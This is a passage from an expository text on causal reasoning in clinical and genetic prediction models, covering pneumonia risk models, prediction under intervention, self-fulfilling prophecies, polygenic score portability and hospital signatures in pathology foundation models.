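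Such figures can improve predictions without being causal, because they summarise much larger datasets than one hospital has. For example, the lung cancer model takes its range for body mass index from PLCOm2012, an established risk calculator in which heavier people have a lower risk of lung cancer. This association belongs in the model because it predicts cancer, but Lai and colleagues warn that it was seen before diagnosis and is not a reason to change anyone's weight. When each hospital trained its own constrained model, PLCOm2012 had a higher AUC at 27 of the 33 hospitals without any local training.

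This fits the view that more data are what matters at least as well as it fits the causal view. To separate the two, someone would have to compare published causal effects with equally precise published associations that are known not to be causal, in a setting where the associations change. Lai and colleagues did not make this comparison.

Li and colleagues came closer by using random graphs as a control. They used a causal graph to direct the attention of TabPFN, a foundation model that makes predictions from small tables without retraining, towards certain features. In simulations where the relations between variables changed, this raised the mean AUC by 0.011, or by 0.029 when they tuned the method on the same kind of change as in the test. Random graphs with as many links produced no gain, and the benefit grew as the researchers revealed more of the true graph, so the causal content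 itself helped in these simulations. On the Swiss patients the method brought no reliable improvement, which the researchers attribute partly to the small cohorts and partly to the lack of any change in how the features related to the outcomes.

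## Choosing treatments, where prediction alone can mislead

A model can predict outcomes accurately at every hospital and still mislead a doctor choosing a treatment. Its predictions describe what happened to similar patients under the care they received, but the doctor needs to know what would happen to this patient with and without a treatment. A model can get that badly wrong, as when most of the unconstrained models in the previous section implied that lowering cholesterol was dangerous.

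Causal knowledge matters more for choosing treatments than for prediction at a new site, where models that use every feature have usually done at least as well as causal models. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model whose predictions stay accurate at a new hospital may still give harmful treatment advice, and a model that correctly estimates a treatment's effect at one hospital may fail at another.

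### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify patients with pneumonia whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), tested eight models on the records of 14,199 inpatients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. For every model, fewer than 1.5% died among the roughly 30% of test patients with the highest predicted chance of survival.

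One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) penalised missed deaths more heavily than false alarms when learning these rules. One version classed 35% of the test patients as low-risk, and 1% of those patients died, which was the standard the project's doctors wanted.

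Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, later said that the program had learned from one of the pneumonia datasets the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia.

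Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 5% of patients with asthma die under intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die in hospital and 13% would die at home. A model with standard training correctly predicts a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. If a hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it would send home all the patients with asthma and no one else, and four times as many of them would die.

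Testing the model at another hospital would not expose this problem, because the pattern holds wherever doctors treat asthma as an emergency. The training data already came from 78 hospitals. By the definition used here, asthma is an ordinary predictor at such hospitals. It becomes a shortcut only when the model's advice changes who gets intensive care, because asthma then no longer leads to intensive care and, through it, to survival.

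Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and Ambrosino and colleagues listed it as a limitation. They could not check it because their data included no outpatients. For the same reason, the belief that patients with asthma would do worse at home comes from medical knowledge rather than these records.

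The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the team considered them too risky to use on patients. The team could have corrected the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women. They preferred logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma was protective but let them see and change the weight.

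Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model whose parts a doctor can inspect as separate graphs. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the graphs for such factors or redrawing them by hand.

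Removing the asthma graph or having an expert redraw it is better than leaving the pattern in place, but neither reveals the risk of treating a patient with asthma at home. Without the graph, the model predicts the same risk for a patient with asthma as for an otherwise similar patient without it, and related inputs such as wheezing may still carry part of the pattern. An expert who redraws the graph has to supply a number that the data don't contain.

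Data on outpatients would help. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived a simpler score from 14,199 inpatients, then tested it on 38,039 other inpatients and on a group of 2,287 patients that included outpatients. The last group provides a better check, although doctors probably sent home the patients they expected to recover.

### Risk under current care and risk under a stated treatment

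A standard model's prediction is an average over the treatments that similar patients received. If A is the treatment, with 1 for treated and 0 for untreated, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, A = 1) × P(A = 1 | X) + P(Y | X, A = 0) × P(A = 0 | X).

The risk a model predicts depends on how often doctors treated the patients in its training data. Suppose that patients with certain test results have a 30% risk of death without a drug and a 10% risk with it. A model learns a risk of 14% at a hospital that gives the drug to 80% of these patients, and 26% at one that gives it to 20%. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues call this the risk "under current care" in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025).

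Prediction under intervention instead estimates a patient's risk if a stated treatment were given or withheld. This is written P(Y[a] | X), where Y[a] is the outcome the patient would have under treatment a. In the example, this risk is 30% without the drug and 10% with it at both hospitals. The difference between the two risks is the treatment's effect for patients with features X.

Estimating these risks from ordinary medical records requires three conditions:

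- There is no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. This fails if doctors give a drug to patients who look frail and nobody records frailty.
- Treated and untreated patients overlap. For every combination of features, some patients must have received the treatment and some must not.
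- The treatment is well defined, so that a patient's recorded outcome is the one the stated treatment would produce. "More aggressive care" fails this test because it could mean many things with different effects.

If all three assumptions hold, P(Y[a] | X) equals P(Y | X, A = a), which a developer can estimate with any good prediction method. The developer can partly check overlap in the data, but no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder.

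The pneumonia data violated the overlap condition because they included no patients treated at home. No algorithm could have estimated the risk of home treatment from these records alone. The developers could have found out which data they lacked by checking the conditions. Standard training instead produced confident predictions of risk under the care patients had received.

Randomised trials satisfy the first two conditions because chance decides who gets the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that purely predictive methods can therefore validly estimate risks under each treatment in a trial. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, and participants may stop taking the treatment. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2024) recommends machine-learning methods that estimate effects for particular kinds of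 patients from trials or from records, and warns that careless use of these methods can produce biased predictions.

### Predictions that do not depend on past prescribing

In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) proposed that models for treatment decisions should be designed from the start to predict outcomes under specified treatments. They see the asthma problem as one case of a general fault. Standard training makes a model's predictions depend on doctors' habits, so the predictions go wrong when those habits change. The earlier vasopressor example has the same fault.

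Their model represents how a measurement, such as a blood test, would change over time without treatment, and adds a separate response to each treatment. Training accounts for when doctors gave treatments and which ones they chose. A doctor can then see the expected course with no further treatment, or compare two treatment plans.

Schulam and Saria simulated hospital patients whose condition declined, stabilised or stayed steady over 24 hours. They trained their model and a standard one on patients treated under three policies. Only policy C violated the assumptions. They then used each model to assess the same test patients after 12 hours. The table shows how far the average patient's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved from its value under policy A. The AUC measures how well the models identified patients who would deteriorate without treatment.

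| Policy in the training data | Change in score, standard model | Change in score, Schulam and Saria's model | AUC, standard model | AUC, Schulam and Saria's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C (breaks the assumptions) | 0.162 | 0.128 | 0.806 | 0.829 |

Under policy B, the new model gave almost exactly the same scores as before, while the standard model's scores changed by about eight points. When the assumptions failed, the new model lost most of its stability, and its ranking of patients changed slightly more than the standard model's did, although its AUC remained higher.

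Schulam and Saria reject training only on untreated patients to predict the risk without treatment, because doctors leave patients untreated for a reason, so these patients differ from those for whom the decision is still open.

They also applied their method to 428 intensive-care patients with signs of kidney failure, to predict creatinine levels under different dialysis schedules. It predicted the recorded levels more accurately than a similar model without treatment effects. For one patient, it predicted that stopping dialysis early would have prevented further improvement. That is plausible, but the patient did receive the dialysis, so nobody can check the prediction without an experiment.

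Prediction under intervention can also help when a model is used at a new hospital. If two hospitals differ only in how often they prescribe a drug, the prediction is the same at both. But the untreated risk and the drug's effect may differ too, for example because one hospital's patients are older or sicker in ways nobody recorded. Scanners, laboratory methods and case mix can still influence the prediction as well.

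### Causal blind spots in models doctors already use

Van Geloven and colleagues describe three common ways of handling treatment in a prediction model and show how doctors can misread the result of each.

Some developers include the treatment as an input to their model. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood-pressure medication and has certain test results, it estimates a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. People who take these drugs are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which the model does not include, so it would be dangerous to conclude that she should stop taking them.

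A model can link a drug to higher risk even when the drug helps everyone. Suppose that among women with the same recorded features, those with past hypertension have a 20% risk without the drug and 16% with it. For the others, the risks are 10% and 8%. If 90% of the women on the drug have past hypertension, but only 10% of the women not taking it do, the average risks are 15.2% with the drug and 11% without it. The drug cuts every woman's risk by a fifth, but the women taking it have a higher average risk because more of them have past hypertension, which the model has no data on.

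The correction is to weight both treatment options by the same mix of patients. If Z is past hypertension,

P(Y[a] | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X).

If half of all these women have past hypertension, the risks are 15% without the drug and 12% with it. The developer needs Z to train the model, but a doctor can use the model without knowing a patient's Z. For this reason, van Geloven and colleagues advise developers to choose a model's predictors separately from the variables that correct for confounding.

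A treatment can be a misleading model input even when it has no confounders. Models of patients with heart conditions have associated obesity with lower mortality. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients without obesity are more likely to have another cause, such as a genetic one, which may be more dangerous and which gaining weight would not remove. Selecting patients by their heart condition creates the association, as selecting inpatients did for pneumonia and appendicitis.

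A model can also mislead when it includes an effect of the treatment or habit being studied. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared to have a lower risk of dying from COVID-19 in a model that also included respiratory diseases. Smoking causes these diseases, so the estimate for smoking left out part of its harm. The paper included a warning against interpreting the result causally, but French policymakers nearly excluded smokers from measures to protect vulnerable people.

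Other developers train only on patients who received the treatment. A review found 58 studies of models that predict outcomes after ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, but 11 stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model may be accurate for patients like those doctors already choose to treat, but it has no data on other patients.

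The third approach is to ignore treatment, as the pneumonia models did. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers did not account for people who started statins during those years. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar patients later took statins, and that low prediction could lead the doctor not to prescribe them.

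These cases show that well-known models can be misread, but the article doesn't measure how many patients this has harmed. Its main recommendation, which would take little effort to follow, is that developers state which treatment a model is meant to inform and under what treatment its predictions hold. A doctor who knew that QRISK3 predicts risk under past prescribing would at least have reason to be cautious about a low score.

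### When a harmful model keeps its accuracy

Hospitals usually monitor a model by checking that it still predicts well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this check because it harms patients. In the paper's example, a cancer centre wants to use less radiotherapy near the end of life because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for patients who a model predicts will live longest.

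The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy, even though it works better on fast-growing tumours. The figures below are invented and assume that radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Patients | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model decides |
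|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months. It also raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, because outcomes now differ more between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved more generally that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has changed no treatments, or only treatments that make no difference to the patients concerned, so a useful model must lose some calibration after deployment.

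Recalibration, the usual remedy, would hide the harm. If the centre refitted the model to recent patients, the model would predict 60% and 20% survival. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated, have an AUC of 0.71, and seem to justify withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours. When a model has changed treatment, those responsible for it have to find out what happened to patients before recalibrating it.

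A model's measured performance can also fall because the model helped patients. Suppose nobody used to receive a preventive drug, and 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients had heart attacks. A model identifies the high-risk patients, doctors treat them, and only 15 of them have heart attacks. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would end a policy that had prevented 15 heart attacks.

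The theory covers a simple case in which the model has one yes-or-no input, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients does not change. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. They did not document a hospital where this had occurred, but they cite scores for small-cell lung cancer that doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis, which is the kind of use that carries this risk.

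*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical case. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, which excludes patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's records will not show the improvement, because none of these patients receive ECMO. Without overlap between treated and untreated patients, the hospital cannot use its records to correct the rule.

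Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Cooper and colleagues suggested the same kind of trial in 1997. They considered it unethical to randomise patients with severe pneumonia to treatment at home, but randomising doctors' access to the model would leave the final decision with the doctor. Guidance from American and European drug regulators, by contrast, focuses on monitoring predictive performance.

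### Removing a biasing signal from lung scans

A developer working with images may have to remove a signal that predicts the outcome well. *Eliminating biasing signals in lung cancer images for prognosis predictions* (Van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem with real CT scans and simulated outcomes. The tumour's size and how varied its tissue looked were both associated with survival. The variation was a sound sign of prognosis, but size was a collider, meaning a common effect of two other variables, and adjusting for a collider can bias the estimated effect of treatment.

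Adjusting for a collider can distort a treatment's apparent effect. For example, suppose a late diagnosis makes tumours larger and also leads doctors to choose a certain treatment. Aggressive disease also makes tumours larger, and it shortens survival. Among patients with tumours of the same size, those diagnosed late will tend to have less aggressive disease, because the delay accounts for some of the tumour's size. Their treatment will therefore appear to work better than it does.

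A network that predicts survival from the whole scan will use tumour size, and so compare patients in this way. The lung-scan team trained their network to put the information about size into a single number in its last layer. They then fitted an ordinary linear regression to all the numbers in that layer except this one. The team's paper, *Using deep learning to make better treatment decisions by eliminating biasing signals*, reports that this gave unbiased predictions in the simulations.

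The technique resembles the shortcut removal described earlier, but here the developer removes tumour size because it biases the comparison between treatments. Tumour size could still predict survival equally well at every hospital, and a developer who only wanted accurate predictions should keep it.

The test favoured the method because the researchers had designed the outcomes and knew which signal to remove. They ask how well the method would work when outcomes arise in a more complicated way. In practice, a developer would need a causal graph to justify calling tumour size a collider. If size instead affected both the choice of treatment and survival, it would be a confounder, and removing it would introduce bias.

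### Whether better prediction gives better estimates of effects

Sceptics might reply that good prediction methods are most of what a developer needs once the right data are available, and a recent test partly supports them. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (November 2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested whether TabPFN, a foundation model for small tables, improves estimates of average treatment effects.

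Their estimators combine two predictions. One is a patient's outcome with and without treatment, and the other is the probability that the patient receives the treatment. In theory, the estimated effect approaches the truth as the data grow if either prediction does. The team simulated patients with four confounders and a known treatment effect. In the harder version, the methods saw only distorted versions of the confounders. These are the results for 1,200 patients, with each patient's predictions coming from models trained on other patients:

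| Prediction method | Average error in the effect | 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 6% | 93% |
| Flexible combination of methods | 12% | 69% |
| Random forest | 19% | 47% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 30% | 5% |

With 5,000 patients, TabPFN's error fell below 2%, while regression's stayed near 30%. In the easier version, where simple regression was exactly right, TabPFN did almost as well. Weckstein and colleagues also simulated treatments and outcomes for real data on mothers and children. TabPFN's average error there was 0.8%, half that of the next best method.

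Better prediction can mislead even in these tests. When the team used the same patients to train TabPFN and to estimate the effect, the model memorised them and so distinguished treated from untreated patients almost perfectly. But its estimates of the probability of treatment were the worst of any method, and its error rose to 2.7% with one of the two main estimators.

More importantly, the simulated data always contained everything needed to correct for confounding. In the blood-pressure example, a perfect predictor with unlimited data would still predict 15.2% with the drug and 11% without it. Flexible prediction therefore can't establish that the three conditions hold, but it helps once someone has. The study also measured only average effects, which don't show which treatment each patient should receive.

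In *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine*, Wilkinson and colleagues (2020) doubt that more complex algorithms can solve the main problems of tailoring care to individuals. One such problem is that nobody observes the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. Suppose that in a large trial 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it. These results would be the same whether the drug helped 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or helped 60% and harmed 40%.

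A prediction under intervention is the risk for patients who share certain recorded features, not one person's response to treatment. Adding features divides patients into smaller groups, but the same uncertainty about individual responses remains within each group. Differences between groups are also hard to detect, because a trial needs about four times as many patients to find a difference in effect between two halves of its participants as to find an average effect of the same size.

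Models that predict treatment response can fail to generalize even when they are trained on the best data, such as data from clinical trials. Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used several trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The models were accurate within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in the others. Training on several trials combined did not improve predictions for another trial.

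Doctors' prescribing habits are unlikely to explain why the models failed to transfer between trials, because trial protocols determined the treatment. The patients, clinics and trial designs differed in other ways, and the models had apparently learned relations specific to each trial. Pooling trials did not improve the predictions, which counts against the hope that more data will be enough, although there were only a handful of trials to pool. The result from Chekroud and colleagues shows that controlling who receives a treatment removes confounding but does not ensure that a model's predictions hold for the next group of patients. It does not show that causal models would have transferred better.

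## Genetic and tissue markers in new populations

Polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait or disease risk, also lose accuracy in new populations. The direction of cause and effect is clearer in genetic data than in hospital records, because no disease can change the DNA a person was born with. Geneticists can therefore test the causal claim directly by checking whether a score transfers better when it gives more weight to the variants that cause the disease. Models that infer a tumour's mutations from a microscope slide are harder to judge, because the tissue shows the effects of many mutations at once.

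### Variants that stand in for a cause

To build a score, researchers first run a genome-wide association study, which tests millions of variants one at a time for an association with the trait. A person's score is then

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …,

where each g is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each β is the variant's estimated effect. About 80% of the people in such studies have European ancestry, and the scores work best for them. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, cite a score for height that explained about 11% of the variation among British participants but 3% among Japanese ones. *Polygenic risk scores in neurological disorders* reports that European-trained scores are 1.6 to 4.5 times less accurate in other ancestries.

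Most variants in a score do not affect the trait themselves. People inherit DNA in long segments, so variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to occur in the same people. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. It allows a harmless variant to serve as a marker for a causal one nearby:

- marker ← inherited segment → causal variant → disease

Suppose each copy of a causal variant adds 1 cm to height. In the training population, 90% of chromosomes with a nearby marker carry the causal variant, compared with 10% of those without the marker. Each copy of the marker then predicts 0.8 cm of extra height. In a second population the shares are 50% and 30%, so each copy predicts only 0.2 cm. A score built in the first population would overstate the marker's effect fourfold in the second, even though the causal variant adds 1 cm in both populations.

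Geneticists say that the marker "tags" the causal variant and don't usually call it a shortcut, but it has the same structure as one. An open path links the marker to the outcome in the training population, and that path differs in other populations. Linkage often weakens in a new population rather than disappearing as a hospital's watermark does, so a score may keep some of its accuracy.

Scores also lose accuracy because variants are more common in some populations than in others. A causal variant found on half of all chromosomes accounts for about five times as much variation in a trait as a variant with the same effect found on only 5%. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* identifies a similar loss of variation in the scored markers as a major reason why accuracy for height falls with genetic distance from the training sample. Finding the causal variants would not prevent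 this loss of accuracy.

### How fine-mapping works

Fine-mapping estimates the probability that each variant is causal, accounting for its correlations with neighbouring variants. *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses SBayesRC, which analyses variants from the whole genome together. The algorithm repeatedly draws a plausible set of variants with nonzero effects, and a variant's estimated probability of being causal is the share of draws that include it. In one simulation, 97.8% of the variants with an estimated probability above 90% were causal.

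If two variants always occur together, each gets a 50% probability of being the causal one, however many people the study includes. To separate them, SBayesRC uses functional annotations, which record, for example, whether a stretch of DNA codes for a protein or has stayed the same across species. At FTO, a gene associated with body weight, many variants had strong associations. Methods without annotations picked the variant with the strongest association, while SBayesRC picked one that earlier research had shown to affect how fat cells produce heat.

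Wu and colleagues found that the higher a variant's estimated probability of being causal, the better its predictive value tended to carry over to other ancestries. But across 48 traits, fine-mapping captured only 0.75% of the estimated causal variants, either individually or in small groups. These accounted for 17.4% of the variation that common variants could explain, and the researchers estimate that accounting for half of it would take about 2 million participants on average. A score limited to known causes would therefore discard most of the useful information, as the models limited to clear causes did in Nastl and Hardt's experiments.

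### Causal variants compared with more diverse data

For this reason, *Leveraging fine-mapping and multipopulation training data to improve cross-population polygenic risk scores* (Weissbrod et al., 2022) combines a fine-mapped score with an ordinary one. Both were trained on British participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested on 49 diseases and traits. Compared with the ordinary score alone, the combination improved accuracy by 7% in South Asian participants and 32% in African participants. These gains are relative, so if a score explained 10% of the variation in Europeans and 2.5% in Africans, a 32% improvement would raise the second figure to 3.3%, leaving most of the gap.

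Weissbrod and colleagues then added data from Biobank Japan and tested 23 traits in East Asian participants. This version was 24% more accurate than the ordinary score and 12% more accurate than the combination without Japanese data. Fine-mapping and the Japanese data therefore each seem to have raised accuracy by a little over 10%.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with SBayesRC, using eight traits, in *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction*. The baseline was a score from European data with one million variants and no annotations.

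| Score tested on East Asian participants | Improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|
| European data, with annotations | 15.9% |
| European and Japanese data, without annotations | 17.4% |
| European and Japanese data, with annotations and seven million variants | 32.9% |

The middle row comes from a different method, so the comparison isn't exact, but in both studies causal information and more diverse data helped by similar amounts and worked well together.

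Only part of the benefit from annotations comes from better transfer to new populations. With seven million variants and annotations, SBayesRC improved accuracy by 34% in African participants and 16% in South Asian participants, but also by 14% in Europeans. In Europeans, adding only the variants improved accuracy by 2.8%, and adding only the annotations improved it by 3.2%. Zheng and colleagues explain that annotations help little if the causal variant is missing from the data, because the marker used in its place may have a different function. The min-max theorem has a similar requirement that a model include every direct cause.

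Results from a newer method suggest that the causal information itself depends on diverse data. In *PRISM*, Tian, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) trained an algorithm to recognise likely causal variants from annotations. The training examples came from fine-mapping in either African or European participants. They used the algorithm's ratings to build scores for four traits and tested each on about 1,100 people of African ancestry. The baseline score already used training data from several ancestries.

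| Source of the fine-mapped examples | Participants | Gain with annotations from the relevant tissue | Gain with annotations from all tissues |
|---|---|---|---|
| African ancestry | 121,177 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| European ancestry | 449,042 | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The African data gave a much larger gain from about a quarter as many people. One possible reason is that some causal variants are common in African populations but rare or absent in European ones. The 13.1% gain has a 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 23%. The researchers chose traits with a clear primary tissue, such as the liver for LDL cholesterol, so other traits may benefit less.

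*Systematic benchmarking of multi-ancestry fine-mapping under variant heterogeneity and LD mismatch* found that fine-mapping ancestries jointly generally makes shared causes easier to find but can miss variants present in only some groups. Errors also remain common when the reference data on linkage don't match the study participants.

### Whether causal variants have the same effects everywhere

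All of this work assumes that a causal variant has much the same effect in different populations. Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, tested this assumption in people with mixed ancestry. They built genetic scores for 53 measured traits, such as height and cholesterol, using data from 343,047 white British participants. They applied the scores to 8,003 people with mainly African ancestry, whose chromosomes also contained some segments of European origin.

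A DNA segment of European origin keeps its European linkage pattern whoever carries it, so if it predicts a trait less well in a person with mainly African ancestry, the cause must be something else, such as a different environment or an interaction with other genes. Hu and colleagues found almost no such loss. They estimated the correlation between causal effects in the two groups at 0.98, with a margin of 0.07. Segments of African origin had about a third of the predictive power of European ones, which they attribute to differences in linkage and in how common the variants are.

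This is some of the best evidence in medicine for the causal claim, because the causal relations stayed nearly constant while the markers failed. But earlier studies with other methods often found much lower correlations, including one of about 0.5 across 26 traits, and Hu and colleagues can't fully explain the disagreement. Their participants also all lived in Britain, and effects might differ more between countries with different diets, healthcare or ways of measuring a trait. The study did not test diseases recorded as present or absent.

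### Differences within one ancestry

Mostafavi and colleagues studied 337,536 white British participants, among whom linkage and the frequency of causal variants hardly differ. They measured how much each score added to the share of variation explained by other information, such as age and sex. Accuracy still varied between groups:

- For diastolic blood pressure, it was 1.15 times as high in women as in men.
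- For body mass index, it was 1.4 times as high in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest.
- For years of schooling, it was twice as high in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived. The measure was the Townsend deprivation index, which stands in for socio-economic status and is not a direct measure of income.

The last difference is as large as the average gap between European and East Asian participants in UK Biobank. Mostafavi and colleagues chose these three traits because earlier work suggested they might show differences of this kind, so the results don't show how common such differences are.

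A score can explain a smaller share of variation because people's environments differ more. If that were the explanation here, total variation should have been greatest in the groups where genes explained the smallest share of it, but the team did not find this pattern. The same variants seemed to matter in every group, with larger effects in the groups where prediction was better. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' result, since an effect can vary with age or deprivation within each ancestry and still have the same average in both ancestries.

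Better fine-mapping could not remove these differences, because it identifies the causal variant but doesn't make its effect the same for everyone. A model would also need data on whatever changes the effect. Parents also pass on their genes and shape their child's home, so a variant can predict schooling partly through the parents' behaviour. Mostafavi and colleagues found that for several traits, accuracy depended on whether the original study had compared siblings, who share their parents, or unrelated people.

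In a preprint of *Three open questions*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a person's genetic distance from the training sample was a poor guide to prediction accuracy. Socio-economic measures explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as genetic distance did. Ancestry mattered more for some traits than others. For several immune-related traits, accuracy fell almost to zero even at moderate genetic distances.

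### Reading mutations from tumour slides

Cancer specialists test tumours for mutations and other molecular markers to help choose a drug. Several groups have trained neural networks to predict these markers from ordinary microscope slides, which would be faster and cheaper than molecular testing. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such networks detect the marker itself or something that tends to occur with it, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

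 The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

In bowel cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict one by recognising the other. Confusing them matters for treatment, because instability suggests that immunotherapy will work, whereas doctors treat the common BRAF mutation with drugs that target it.

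Dawood and colleagues first measured which markers occurred together in each dataset. They then tested the networks separately within groups of patients who had the same status for a related marker or the same tumour grade, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. Suppose 80% of high-grade tumours and 20% of low-grade tumours have a mutation, and the two grades are equally common. A network that predicted the mutation from grade alone would have an AUC of 0.8 overall but 0.5 within each grade.

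Real networks lost part of their performance in this test. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* gives results for two models that predicted mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer, using features from TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides. One model predicted only TP53, and the other predicted several markers together, which might have helped it distinguish them.

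| Model | Original dataset, all tumours (AUC) | Original dataset, high-grade only | Outside dataset, all tumours | Outside dataset, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several markers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Predicting several markers together helped on the outside dataset but did not solve the problem. Among high-grade tumours, the AUC of an earlier type of network fell from 0.70 in the original dataset to 0.36 in the outside one, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to a weaker link between TP53 mutations and high grade in the outside dataset. That can't be the full explanation, because how common a mutation is among high-grade tumours does not by itself change the AUC within that group. Other correlated features or a small sample may have contributed.

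A lower AUC within one grade also doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours more abnormal, grade is a real effect of the mutation, and any model will rank patients less accurately when they all have the same grade. A comparison with tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, is more informative. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, the networks scored just over 80% on some tasks, compared with about 75% for grade alone.

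Dawood and colleagues call for models that include causal structure but did not build one. They also point out that separating the markers would require data covering many more combinations of them. A causal graph could show which combinations to collect, but researchers would still need data from patients who have them.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Slides also differ between hospitals because laboratories use different stains and scanners. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, then calculated

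robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

If 30 of the 50 neighbours shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, the index would be 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the older version it was meant to improve on. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's representation with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

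A model can encode the hospital without relying on it, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common diagnosis among its neighbours. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of the neighbours responsible for wrong diagnoses would have come from the same hospital as the misdiagnosed image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the hospital signature was contributing to wrong diagnoses.

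Kömen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* and found weaknesses in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that those trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). This supports the view that more data help, although the models also differed in other ways.

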